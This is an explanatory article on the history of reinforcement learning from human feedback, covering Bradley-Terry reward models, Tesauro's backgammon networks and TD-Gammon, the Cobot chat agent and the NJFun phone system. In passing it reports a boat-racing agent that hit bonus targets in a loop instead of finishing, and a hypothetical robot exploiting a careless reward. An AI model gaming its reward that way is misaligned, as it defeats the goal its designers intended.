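# Why learning from human feedback stayed marginal in reinforcement learning until 2017

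## Human feedback in reinforcement learning and the explanations for its small role

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In most RL research, the reward is a number that code computes, such as a game's score or the distance a simulated robot has walked. A smaller line of work, going back to the late 1980s, uses human feedback instead. A person watches the program and rates its behaviour, presses a reward button, or picks the better of two attempts, and the program learns from those judgements.

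For about three decades, few RL researchers worked on learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks on people's comparisons of short video clips. Interest then grew, and it grew much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose basic idea is more than thirty years old, is now an established stage in making language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with enabling ChatGPT's success.

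### An agent in a small room

In a simple example, a robot starts in one corner of a four-by-four grid, and its charger is in the opposite corner. At each step it can move up, down, left or right. The robot is the agent, and its policy is the rule by which it picks a move in each square. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step that measures how well it is doing. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the simplest reward scheme for a grid like this, which gives −1 for every time step and 1 for reaching the goal. If the last move earns both, the shortest route of six moves totals −5 and a ten-move route totals −9. A trajectory is the record of squares and moves from one run.

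Nobody tells the robot which moves were right, so it has to find out by trying them, and the reward may arrive many steps after the move that earned it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the most important distinguishing features of RL. Many methods cope with the delay by estimating a value for each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. On the shortest route, the square beside the charger has a value of 0 (−1 for the move, plus 1 for arriving) and the starting corner has a value of −5. An agent with accurate values only has to move to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

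With sixteen squares, the agent can keep its values in a table with one entry per square. A table quickly becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. Even a camera with only ten by ten black-and-white pixels can produce about 10^30 different images, so the robot will hardly ever see the same one twice. It needs function approximation, which means fitting a formula or network that takes a description of the situation and returns an estimate. Experience in one situation then carries over to similar ones. The older approach uses hand-coded features, which are numbers a designer chooses as relevant, such as the distance to the charger and whether a wall lies ahead. The program learns a weight for each feature and adds up the weighted features. In deep RL, a many-layered neural network takes the raw pixels and learns its own features during training.

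### Where a person can come in

The most common job for a person in RL is to write the reward. For the robot and its charger this takes one line of code, but it can be hard even when the goal is plain. Sutton and Barto recount a 2016 study in which Reddy and colleagues wanted a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded the glider at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but learning failed. They tried other signals and got the best results from one that most people would not have thought of first, which combined vertical wind speed and vertical wind acceleration at every time step. Mistakes in the reward can also go unnoticed until the agent exploits them. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to keep hitting bonus targets along the track because this earned more reward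 than finishing the race.

Sutton and Barto describe tinkering with the reward as common practice, in which the designer runs the agent, compares its behaviour with the intended behaviour, adjusts the reward and runs the agent again. Human judgement was therefore always part of RL, but designers applied it between runs, and the learning algorithm received none of it as data.

A person can instead demonstrate the task, say by steering the robot to its charger, and the program can copy the moves or infer a reward that would explain them. This requires someone who can do the task well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that judging is easier, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. Demonstrations have their own literature and do not count as human feedback below.

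In learning from human feedback, a person evaluates what the agent did, without changing its code or taking the controls. The evaluation may be a rating, a reward signal from a button, or a comparison of two behaviours, and each recorded judgement is a label. Systems differ in how much they depend on this feedback. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi consider the most common arrangement to be one in which the agent learns from R + F, where R is a programmed reward and F is the person's. The person can speed up learning or adapt it to personal taste, but the agent could still learn from R alone. In other systems the person is the only source of reward, so there is no task without labels.

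### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

The simplest way to use a label is to give it to the agent as its reward for that moment, but the agent then learns only while somebody is watching. A reward model removes this restriction. It is a function fitted to the labels that predicts how the person would judge a piece of behaviour, including behaviour the person has never seen, and its output serves as the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of separating reward learning from agent training. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, for which good tools exist. Researchers can test the model before any agent trains on it. The agent can also practise on as many runs as computing power allows, while people label only a fraction of them.

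Ratings give the model a number to aim at. A comparison gives only a winner, and something has to connect winners to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians know from the analysis of paired comparisons. Let r(a) and r(b) be the scores that the reward model assigns to behaviours a and b. The probability that a person prefers a is then

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)).

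Suppose the model scores one walk across the room at 2 and another at 1. Since exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first walk is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Because the probability depends only on the difference, scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

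Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This is done by minimising the sum of −ln P over all labels, where P is the probability the model gave to the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks the first walk, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person picks the second. The fitting procedure pushes the two scores towards each other after the second choice more strongly than it would push them apart after the first. The formula allows for human error, but it assumes that people slip more often when two options are close and that each judgement is independent of the last.

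### How small the role was

Researchers studied learning from human feedback long before 2017. Kaufmann and colleagues trace a continuous line of research from 2001 that includes agents that learned from rewards given by people, agents that took advice or criticism, and preference-based RL, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. By 2017 there were enough preference-based algorithms for Wirth and colleagues to survey them. The work was marginal in the sense that it had little influence in the wider field, and the evidence for that comes from textbooks, publication venues and the field's best-known results.

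The clearest evidence comes from the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, which has a section on designing reward signals. They discuss rewards for subgoals, shaping (starting with an easy reward and making it stricter), and automatic search over candidate rewards. When the designer has no idea what the reward should be, they recommend learning from an expert's demonstrations. They do not mention ratings or comparisons by people in the section. Its bibliographical notes contain one sentence on early efforts at "advice and teaching", with four references, all from 1992 to 1996. The index has no entry for human feedback, though it lists "evaluative feedback", the book's term for reward in general. The references include plenty of work from 2017, but not the paper by Christiano and colleagues or either of the two 2011 papers.

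Sutton and Barto's omission of human feedback is good evidence of what two leading figures thought a student needed to know. It is weaker evidence of how much work existed, because they write in their preface that they had room for only a small part of the field and chose according to their own long-standing interests. There is less evidence for the earlier period. The first edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 1998) covers the RL problem and three elementary families of solution methods: dynamic programming, Monte Carlo methods and temporal-difference learning. All three take the reward as given. That was the core of the subject, though this outline of the book doesn't rule out a passing mention of human teachers.

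Surveys of the field also suggest that work on human feedback could get into good venues but did not attract a large following. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi surveyed papers from 2010 to 2019 on RL with a person in the loop, drawing on robotics, human-computer interaction and game AI. They found that the subject had "not been widely adopted" even in human-computer interaction, where one might have expected it to fit naturally. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) used keyword searches for papers from 2008 to 2024 and included 141 in its final survey, or about eight a year. The searches covered human-agent interaction well beyond reward learning, as well as the boom years after 2017. However, the survey included only a selection of papers, so the figure gives no more than a rough sense of scale. The conferences searched include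 NeurIPS and AAAI, two of the most prestigious in AI. Year-by-year citation counts would be a more direct measure of the work's following.

The work had no settled name either. Christiano and colleagues called theirs preference-based RL, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the label RLHF came into use only in 2021 and 2022. Meanwhile, Lambert observes, most of the prominent developments in RL before ChatGPT came from problems with a definite measure of success, such as Go and the control of plasma in a fusion reactor.

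None of this holds for machine learning as a whole. Search engines and recommendation services had long learned from relevance ratings, star ratings and clicks, in quantities that no RL laboratory could match. Clicks were also used in RL. Sutton and Barto describe work by Theocharous and colleagues (2015), who trained a system to choose which offer a bank's website should show to a visitor. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 otherwise, and the larger of their two data sets held about four million interactions. Adobe announced in 2016 that the method would become a standard part of its marketing software. Clicks fall just outside human feedback as defined above, because a visitor who clicks on a loan offer is pursuing the loan, not evaluating an agent. Still, the example shows that engineers knew how to learn from people's reactions at scale, even though deliberate judgements of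 an agent's behaviour stayed rare in RL.

### Six explanations and how to test them

At least six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Four facts about each early system help distinguish these explanations: how many labels it used, what kind of model learned from them, how hard the task was, and whether a programmed reward was also available.

The most obvious explanation is that human labels take too long to collect. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that basic RL methods can need millions of samples to find a good policy. A person who judged one sample every five seconds would need almost 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to judge a million. Each comparison also provides at most one bit of information. If this held the approach back, early projects should have stopped when their trainers ran out of patience, while results were still improving with more labels. A sharper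 test is to replace the person with synthetic feedback, which is labels from a program that knows the true reward and requires no human time. Whether an early method can master a hard task with unlimited synthetic labels shows whether it was limited by human time or by something else.

Perhaps the models were too weak to generalize from human labels. A lookup table cannot apply a judgement about one situation to another, and a weighted sum of hand-coded features generalizes only in ways the designer anticipated. If this explanation is right, early systems should have relied heavily on task-specific features, and the same kind of feedback should have started to work on raw images soon after deep networks became practical in RL. However, weak function approximation also held back agents that learned from programmed rewards, so by itself it would explain slow progress throughout RL but not the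 small share of work that used human feedback. The explanation also needs evidence that weak models hindered learning from people more than learning from programmed rewards.

The choice of tasks may also have kept learning from human feedback marginal. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list grid worlds and a reduced version of Pac-Man among the usual test beds, and note that grid worlds are appealing because experiments run fast and the people giving feedback need no special knowledge. But a demonstration on a grid of sixteen squares is unlikely to persuade someone who could program the reward in a minute. Researchers might, however, have picked small tasks because labels were expensive or models weak. In that case, the method should fail on larger tasks, or need far more labels or new features. If the choice of task was itself the cause, the method should transfer to larger problems more or less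 unchanged, and researchers never tried it on them.

Another possible explanation is that researchers preferred programmed rewards out of habit. A programmed reward is free, exact and the same for every laboratory, which makes results easy to compare. In Sutton and Barto's definition of RL, the environment supplies the reward as a single number at each step, and researchers trained on that definition may not see it as their job to ask where the number comes from. If habit played a role, benchmarks would come with built-in scores, and researchers would keep refining rewards by hand even where that was laborious. The strongest evidence would be a workable method for learning from people that went unused while suitable tasks were available.

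Human signals may also make poor rewards. RL theory assumes a fixed reward for a given situation and action, but human preferences drift, as Lambert stresses, even over a long labelling session. People also react late, and it is often unclear whether they are judging the last move or the whole sequence. An agent that takes such signals literally can learn the wrong behaviour. If a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards its charger but forgets to penalise steps away from it, the robot earns the most by moving back and forth for ever. Testing this explanation requires evidence from real trainers, because a program that computes the true reward has none of these problems. If the explanation is right, agents should do worse on people's signals than on synthetic ones. They should also improve when researchers keep the same people and task and change only how the algorithm interprets the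 signal.

The last possibility is that hardly anyone needed the method. When a game has a score, a human judge adds only expense and error. By contrast, Lambert asked two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and compared the results. A reader has to judge which poem is better, because no code can. Household robots raised the same difficulty much earlier, since nobody knows how to write a formula for good housekeeping, but no robot could do the chores well enough for fine judgements to matter. If this explanation is right, the method should have spread, with little change to the algorithm, soon after agents began to produce work that only people could assess. Laboratories should also have been willing to pay for labels in quantities that earlier researchers had thought too expensive.

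## Backgammon, 1988–1995: expert preferences give way to self-play

Backgammon allows an unusually direct comparison between human judgements and a programmed reward. In the late 1980s, the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro trained neural networks to play the game using his own choices of moves. A few years later, he trained the same kind of network using only the results of games.

In backgammon, two players race their checkers round a board in opposite directions, moving as the dice allow. A player can hit a lone enemy checker, which sends it back to the far end, or build blockades in the opponent's path. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins, and wins double (a "gammon") if the opponent has taken none off. The game has an estimated 10^20 positions or more, far too many to store a value for each in a table. Each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each,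 so a program cannot look far ahead and has to judge a position as it stands.

### From scores to comparisons

Tesauro's first networks learned from his own ratings of moves. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a database of 3,202 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves from −100 to +100. He could not score every legal move, and most were left unscored. Without any of these, the network would have missed many bad moves during training. Tesauro and Sejnowski therefore included some of them with random scores between −65 and +35, assuming that a move the expert had passed over was probably bad. Their best network won nearly 60 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. The network relied on hand-coded features, and a version without them won only about 41 per cent.

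In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989), Tesauro stopped asking experts to score moves, because scoring every alternative, including the hopeless ones, would take an enormous amount of time, and because experts in many fields don't think in absolute scores. It is more natural to record the moves available to an expert at work and the one he picks. The network then learns that the chosen move leads to a better board than each of the others.

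The data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. He left out pure races, where the two sides can no longer hit or block each other, and sorted the remaining positions into four kinds of endgame and a large default category. He trained a separate network on each category, using about 4,000 positions for the default category and about 1,000 for each of the others. In a position with 20 legal moves, his choice yields 19 comparisons, one with each rejected move. At that rate, the roughly 8,000 choices gave about 150,000 comparisons. The 19 comparisons from one position are far from independent, since the same move wins all of them.

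This is a borderline case of human feedback. Tesauro was playing rather than evaluating a program's behaviour, so his records are demonstrations that the training procedure turned into comparisons. He also used no reinforcement learning, because the trained network scored the legal moves and played the highest-scoring one. But the model he fitted closely resembles the reward models that later researchers fitted to human comparisons.

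### Two mirrored half-networks

With ordinary training, a network that takes in two boards and outputs 1 or 0 to indicate the better one can be inconsistent in two ways. It may pick a different board when the same two swap places, or it may rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which leaves no best move.

Tesauro solved both problems by splitting the network into two halves that do not interact until the output. One half reduces board a to a single number, s(a), and the other reduces board b to s(b). Both halves use the same weights, except that their connections to the output have opposite signs. The output therefore depends on s(a) − s(b), and with the S-shaped output function common in such networks, it equals the Bradley-Terry probability that a is better.

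If s(a) is 0.8 and s(b) is 0.3, the output is 0.62. Swapping the boards reverses the sign of the difference and gives 0.38, so board a still ranks higher. The rankings can't form a cycle because each board has a single score. The design also provides an absolute score for any board, although the expert never supplied one.

Tesauro arrived at the same structure as the Bradley-Terry model by requiring consistent rankings, though he did not mention the model. Others later used this structure with the explicit formula. *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) describes RankNet, a 2005 method for ordering search results that Microsoft's Bing adopted. RankNet applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two documents' scores and minimises the −ln P penalty. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) also joins copies of one rating network at the output, for two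 or more items at a time.

### What a few thousand choices could teach

On 200 test positions from the default category, the comparison network picked Tesauro's own move 65 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a network that learned from scores. Changes in the four endgame categories ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six. In full games, the new networks won 64 per cent against Gammontool, up from 59, and about 42 per cent against Tesauro, up from an estimated 35. The earlier networks had made a terrible blunder about once every two games. The new ones blundered less often, and Tesauro could understand the blunders they made.

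The seven-point gain in the default category, which Tesauro called huge, amounts to only 14 of 200 positions. The older system played 500 games against Gammontool, so its 59 per cent win rate has a margin of error of about four points either way. All the results favour comparisons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The comparison networks had no hidden units, the intermediate units that let a network represent how one fact about the board changes the importance of another. Each network computed a weighted sum of its inputs, using about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the score-trained network. A weighted sum can express that exposed checkers are bad, but not that a point on the board is useful as a block early in the game and becomes a liability later. Tesauro tried adding hidden units but found no improvement, which he described as unexplained.

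Perhaps a larger network had little more to learn about backgammon, or perhaps there were too few human examples to learn it from. Tesauro's later work supports the second explanation. When he trained networks on their own games, wins against Gammontool rose from 56 per cent with 10 hidden units to 62 per cent with 20 and 66 per cent with 40, so the game does contain patterns that a weighted sum misses. By contrast, networks trained on a fixed set of about 1,700 expert choices from a simple endgame began to overfit above a certain size, learning accidental features of the examples. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because Tesauro and Sejnowski had found that hidden units helped when the network learned from scores. The self-taught networks had more data, but it was also of a different kind.

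If a shortage of data is the right explanation, the cost of labels and the weakness of early models are hard to separate as causes. A researcher with a few thousand labels may gain nothing from a more powerful network, and would then have little reason to move beyond a simple one.

Tesauro used human expertise to build a champion program, Neurogammon, which combined multilayer networks with expert training data and hand-coded features. Tesauro (1989) reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that it won all five of its matches in the backgammon competition in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament.

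### TD-Gammon

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, then removed the expert from training. This work led to TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself. Its first version received only the raw board, encoded in 198 inputs that gave the number of checkers at each location and the side to move.

In the simplest version, the network's output P is an estimate of the probability that White wins. The weights start out random, so the program plays randomly at first. On each turn it rolls the dice, generates every legal move and evaluates the resulting boards. It picks the board with the highest P when White is to move and the lowest when Black is.

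After each move it adjusts its weights by a rule called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference and λ is the Greek letter lambda. Richard Sutton had proposed the rule in 1988. The rule treats the estimate after the next move, P(t+1), as a better guide than the current one, P(t), and changes the weights w by

Δw = α (P(t+1) − P(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

The learning rate α sets the size of each step, and Tesauro used 0.1. The gradient ∇P(k) gives the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. If the estimate for White rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the program takes the difference of 0.10 as a sign that 0.50 was too low and raises its estimate for that position. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by amounts that shrink with distance. With λ at 0.7, Tesauro's setting, the correction is scaled by 0.7 for the position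 one step back and by 0.49 for the one before it. Setting λ to 0 would correct only the latest estimate, and setting it to 1 would in effect train every position directly on the final result.

When the game ends, the result, 1 if White has won and 0 if Black has, replaces P(t+1) in the formula. This result is the only reward in the process. The full version had four outputs instead of one, for ordinary wins and gammons by each side.

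Tesauro expected little from self-play. Games between random players can last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play, and the untrained networks won only about 1 per cent of games against Gammontool. But within a few thousand games they had learned to hit the opponent, play safe and build blocking points. The largest network in this first series, with 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games in two weeks on an IBM workstation.

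For comparison, Tesauro trained networks with the same input encoding on more than 15,000 of his own recorded choices. In a separate series of self-play networks, he added Neurogammon's hand-coded features to the raw board. He reported those results in a shorter conference paper, also called *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*.

| Network | Source of training signal | Hand-coded features | Wins against Gammontool |
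|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparison-trained network | More than 15,000 expert choices | No | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Expert data | Yes | 65% |
| Self-play, 40 hidden units | Results of 200,000 games | No | 66.2% |
| Self-play, 80 hidden units | Results of over 300,000 games | Yes | 73% |

Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60 per cent of games against Gammontool and an expert about 75 per cent. In matches of 10,000 games each, the self-play network without features won 55 per cent against the comparison-trained network and 50 per cent against Neurogammon. On 500 test positions, however, it matched Tesauro's preferred move less often than the comparison-trained networks did, so agreement with the expert was an imperfect guide to winning.

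Human knowledge still helped, but as input features instead of training labels. With Neurogammon's features, the self-play network won nearly 60 per cent of its games against Neurogammon. Networks with these features became the basis of TD-Gammon 1.0, which played strong humans from 1991. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games to three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and looked slightly further ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

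Because dice add luck, expert analysis of the program's moves was stronger evidence of its skill than results from a few dozen games. Robertie judged it extremely close to the world's best players, and Kit Woolsey, another top player, thought it evaluated positions far better than he did. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the program eventually surpassed the best humans when it used shallow lookahead, and several other programmers replicated its success.

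### Why Tesauro left human judgement behind

The self-play network trained on 200,000 games, 500 times as many as the 400 the expert had recorded. At ten minutes a game, a person would need about sixteen years of full-time play to produce that many. Each of the expert's games, however, carried much more information. Tesauro estimated that the result of a game carries one bit, or two if it includes gammons. A choice among 20 moves carries up to 4.3 bits, and the expert makes one at every turn. By this rough count, the expert's 15,000 choices held at most 65,000 bits and the 200,000 results held 200,000 to 400,000, only three to six times as much. Self-play made up for the lower yield per game by playing many more games, which required only computing time.

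Tesauro said that learning from results saved labour and removed any fixed limit on the amount of data. He also pointed out that imitation had given his comparison-trained networks a human style that favoured blocking, which often led to complicated positions they could not evaluate properly. A self-taught network at least trains on the positions that its own style produces.

Experts can also be wrong. Tesauro reports that for thirty years nearly all of them played certain opening rolls by slotting, which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of gaining a valuable point. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers. Analysts compare such moves by having a computer play each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and this showed that splitting was better. Top players tried it, won tournaments with it, and almost completely abandoned slotting. A network trained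 on the older experts' preferences would have learned the inferior move, and more labels of the same kind would only have made it more confident in it.

These were not arguments against human data in general. In 1992 Tesauro called for more work on the advantages of each approach and suggested that combining them might work better than either alone.

### How far the lesson reaches

Backgammon suits self-play because the rules determine who has won, so the reward is exact and needs no human labelling. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly and as often as needed. Tesauro warned that robot control and financial trading might lack this advantage. Backgammon is unusually suitable even among games, because the dice push the learner into varied positions and ensure that even random play eventually ends. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder.

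*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) went further and argued that TD learning had not been essential to the success. Pollack and Blair started with a network of 3,980 weights, all zero, made small random changes and moved the weights towards any changed version that beat the current one. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40 per cent of its games against an opponent called Pubeval. They credited the self-play set-up and the game itself, in which a lucky roll can reverse the players' fortunes until late on. Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) that his 1992 network with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56 per cent against Pubeval. The gap is large, so the learning rule clearly mattered, but the 40 per cent still suggests that backgammon is well suited to learning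 by self-play.

Tesauro had trained Pubeval, the opponent in these tests, on expert preferences and placed it in the public domain. It consists of two weighted sums of the raw board, one for races and one for everything else. His self-play network with 10 hidden units won only 50.7 per cent against it. Programmers continued to use Pubeval as a standard opponent long after its training method had fallen out of use in backgammon. Higgins (2012) was still measuring a new network against it in *pubeval benchmark*, a message to a backgammon programmers' mailing list.

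Tesauro had proposed comparison training for a much wider range of problems than board games. His 1989 paper opens with choices among foreign policies, medical treatments and dinners. He tested the method on backgammon because he already had considerable experience with networks for that game. In backgammon, the expert's preference stood in for who wins, which a program could measure directly. Self-play could not have replaced the expert in choosing dinners or foreign policies, because no rules define a winner there.

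## Cobot, 2000–2001: rewards from the users of a chat community

A program can identify the winner of a backgammon game, but a conversation has no winner. In May 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs and elsewhere began training an agent called Cobot in an online chat community, using only rewards from the people there. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues explain that they wanted users to find the agent's actions useful, interesting or entertaining. They thought that hand-written rules for when to take each action would be inaccurate and soon out of date.

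### The Living Room

The community was LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual mansion that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users moved between rooms, talked to others there, and typed verbs to act out gestures, such as "comfort" followed by another user's name. Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people.

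Cobot was popular before it learned from rewards. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, and users could ask for them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that after this service opened, interactions directed at Cobot rose from 3 in every 1,000 events in the room to more than 50, over twice the figure for the next most popular participant. Cobot could also chat by taking sentences from documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto, choosing ones that shared words with a user's remark. But with few exceptions, it acted only when somebody addressed it.

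The new version also acted unprompted, choosing one of nine actions every few minutes. Four raised the topic of sports or politics, either by proposing to discuss it or by quoting a sentence from the *Boston Globe*'s coverage of it. Two started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent.

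Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also treated some everyday verbs as weaker signals, such as "hug" as a reward and "spank" as a punishment. It applied all feedback to its latest unprompted action, so a user who hugged Cobot for a witty reply actually rewarded the roll call or headline that came before it. Isbell and colleagues accepted such mistakes as noise.

### A separate function for each user

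Cobot learned a separate function for each user instead of one for the whole community. Users' tastes differed, so it had to take account of who was in the room. A single function would have needed about 250 extra features to do this, which would have slowed learning. Isbell and colleagues also expected users to lose interest quickly if their feedback had no visible effect, and they wanted to stop a few keen trainers from dictating Cobot's behaviour towards everyone else.

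Each function was a weighted sum of hand-coded features that described the social situation: how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were present, which kinds of verbs people had been using, how busy the room was, which room Cobot was in, and whether there had been a roll call recently. One more feature was always 1, so its weights captured preferences that held in every situation. Every feature had nine weights, one per action, and a positive weight made that action more likely.

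When several users were present, Cobot mixed their policies. Isbell and colleagues cite Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) for the method. Rewards from different people cannot simply be added up, because a person who gives rewards twice as large should not have twice the influence. But comparing one person's rewards with each other shows which policies that person prefers. Shelton's algorithm estimates those preferences and gives everyone present the same total voting power.

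Shelton's algorithm stores users' preferences separately from their votes so that it can recalculate the votes whenever somebody arrives or leaves. Suppose Ann wants only roll calls, and Ben wants roll calls half the time and silence the other half. If Cobot learned votes directly, Ben's rewards would push his vote all the way to silence, because averaging that with Ann's vote gives the even mix he likes. When Ann left, Cobot would then stay silent all the time, which Ben never wanted. With Ben's preference for an even mix stored, the algorithm can change his vote when Ann leaves. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could get a result they prefer by changing only their own vote. Shelton's own tests used small simulated problems with programmed rewards.

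### Five months of feedback

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, or about 413 a day. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of these actions at least once, about 21 a day or one in twenty. This feedback came from 254 users. With five to twenty people usually in the room, the chance that a given person would respond to an action was roughly 1 per cent or less.

Users averaged 12.5 events each, but the distribution was very uneven. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and only 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the total. The average user's feedback, spread over nine actions, comes to one or two responses per action in five months.

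Cobot learned clear preferences from a few users' rewards. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for M chose them with a probability of 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for S chose them with a probability of 0.38. Choosing at random would give each action a probability of 0.11. The policies matched each user's pattern of rewards, and when M was in the room, Cobot's actions shifted strongly towards roll calls.

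For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to random choice. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most people gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that some may not have had a consistent one. The model may also have contributed, because it treated quoting any sentence from the sports pages as the same action and had no feature describing the sentence. If a user rewarded a funny headline and punished a dull one, the two responses cancelled out.

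A few users' preferences seemed to depend on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated itself. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room. Isbell and colleagues found these cases by comparing the weights on each situational feature with the weights on the feature that was always 1. Their own observation of the users suggested that the differences made sense, but they call this evidence anecdotal. With so little data per user, some of the differences may be due to chance.

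### Why the average reward fell

A rising average reward is the standard sign of success in most RL experiments, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues also tracked the total amount of feedback, counting punishments as positive numbers, and that fell too. So users were responding less, not simply switching from rewards to punishments.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Tastes change, and LambdaMOO users prized novelty, so an action that amused people in May could irritate them by August. Users also gave less feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. To support the second explanation, they note that M and S responded less often over time even though Cobot had learned their preferences. They conclude that average reward is "an inadequate and perhaps even inappropriate" measure of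 performance in this setting.

If satisfied users do go quiet, an algorithm that treats silence as a reward of zero will underestimate how much they like an action. Suppose a user gives +1 for each of the first 20 roll calls and then stops because she is content. After 200 roll calls, her average reward has dropped from 1 to 0.1, although her opinion hasn't changed. An action she has given +1 only one time in five now has twice the average reward.

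The decline in M's and S's feedback is weaker evidence of satisfaction than Isbell and colleagues suggest. Their feedback would also have declined if they had grown bored with Cobot or with giving it feedback. The experiment had no comparison agent that chose its actions at random, so it is unclear whether learning made Cobot better company. The policy Cobot learned for M matched M's rewards, which shows that the algorithm worked but not that M enjoyed the result. Separating satisfaction from boredom requires controlled studies of how people give reward, which other researchers began a few years later. Isbell and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment in LambdaMOO, so nobody could easily check or build on their results.

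An earlier report on the same data, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), proposed adding new actions to keep Cobot fresh and interesting as users' tastes changed. But Cobot would have to learn about each new action from scratch, and users were already giving it less feedback.

### NJFun: 311 telephone calls

Two of Cobot's developers, Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns, also worked on NJFun, an AT&T telephone system that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. NJFun learned from people's calls, but a program supplied its reward (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011, *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*).

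NJFun had to find out what activity a caller wanted, where, and at what time of day. Speech recognition was unreliable, and in one call a request for a historic site came through as a request for a zoo. At each point the system had to choose whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to ask the caller to confirm the answer. Designers disagreed about which choices were best.

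For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls, while NJFun chose at random between two sensible actions at every decision point. From the logs, Singh and colleagues estimated R(s,a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a), the probability that state s′ would follow. They then calculated the value of each action from

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

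where the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best choice in whatever state comes next, weighted by how likely that state is. The learned policy picks the action with the highest value.

Singh and colleagues could estimate these probabilities from 311 calls only because they had made the problem very small. NJFun used 14 variables to run a conversation, but they reduced these to seven coarse features for learning. One feature had three values for the recogniser's confidence and two for a caller's yes or no to a confirmation question. Another recorded only whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This left 62 possible states, 42 of them with a choice of two actions. They left out information that might have helped, such as the average recognition score so far, because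 a larger table would have required too many human conversations. Even so, eight states came up fewer than ten times.

The reward was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. In a test with 21 new people and 124 calls, the learned policy completed 64 per cent of tasks, compared with 52 per cent in training. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the gain was significant on a measure that gave partial credit.

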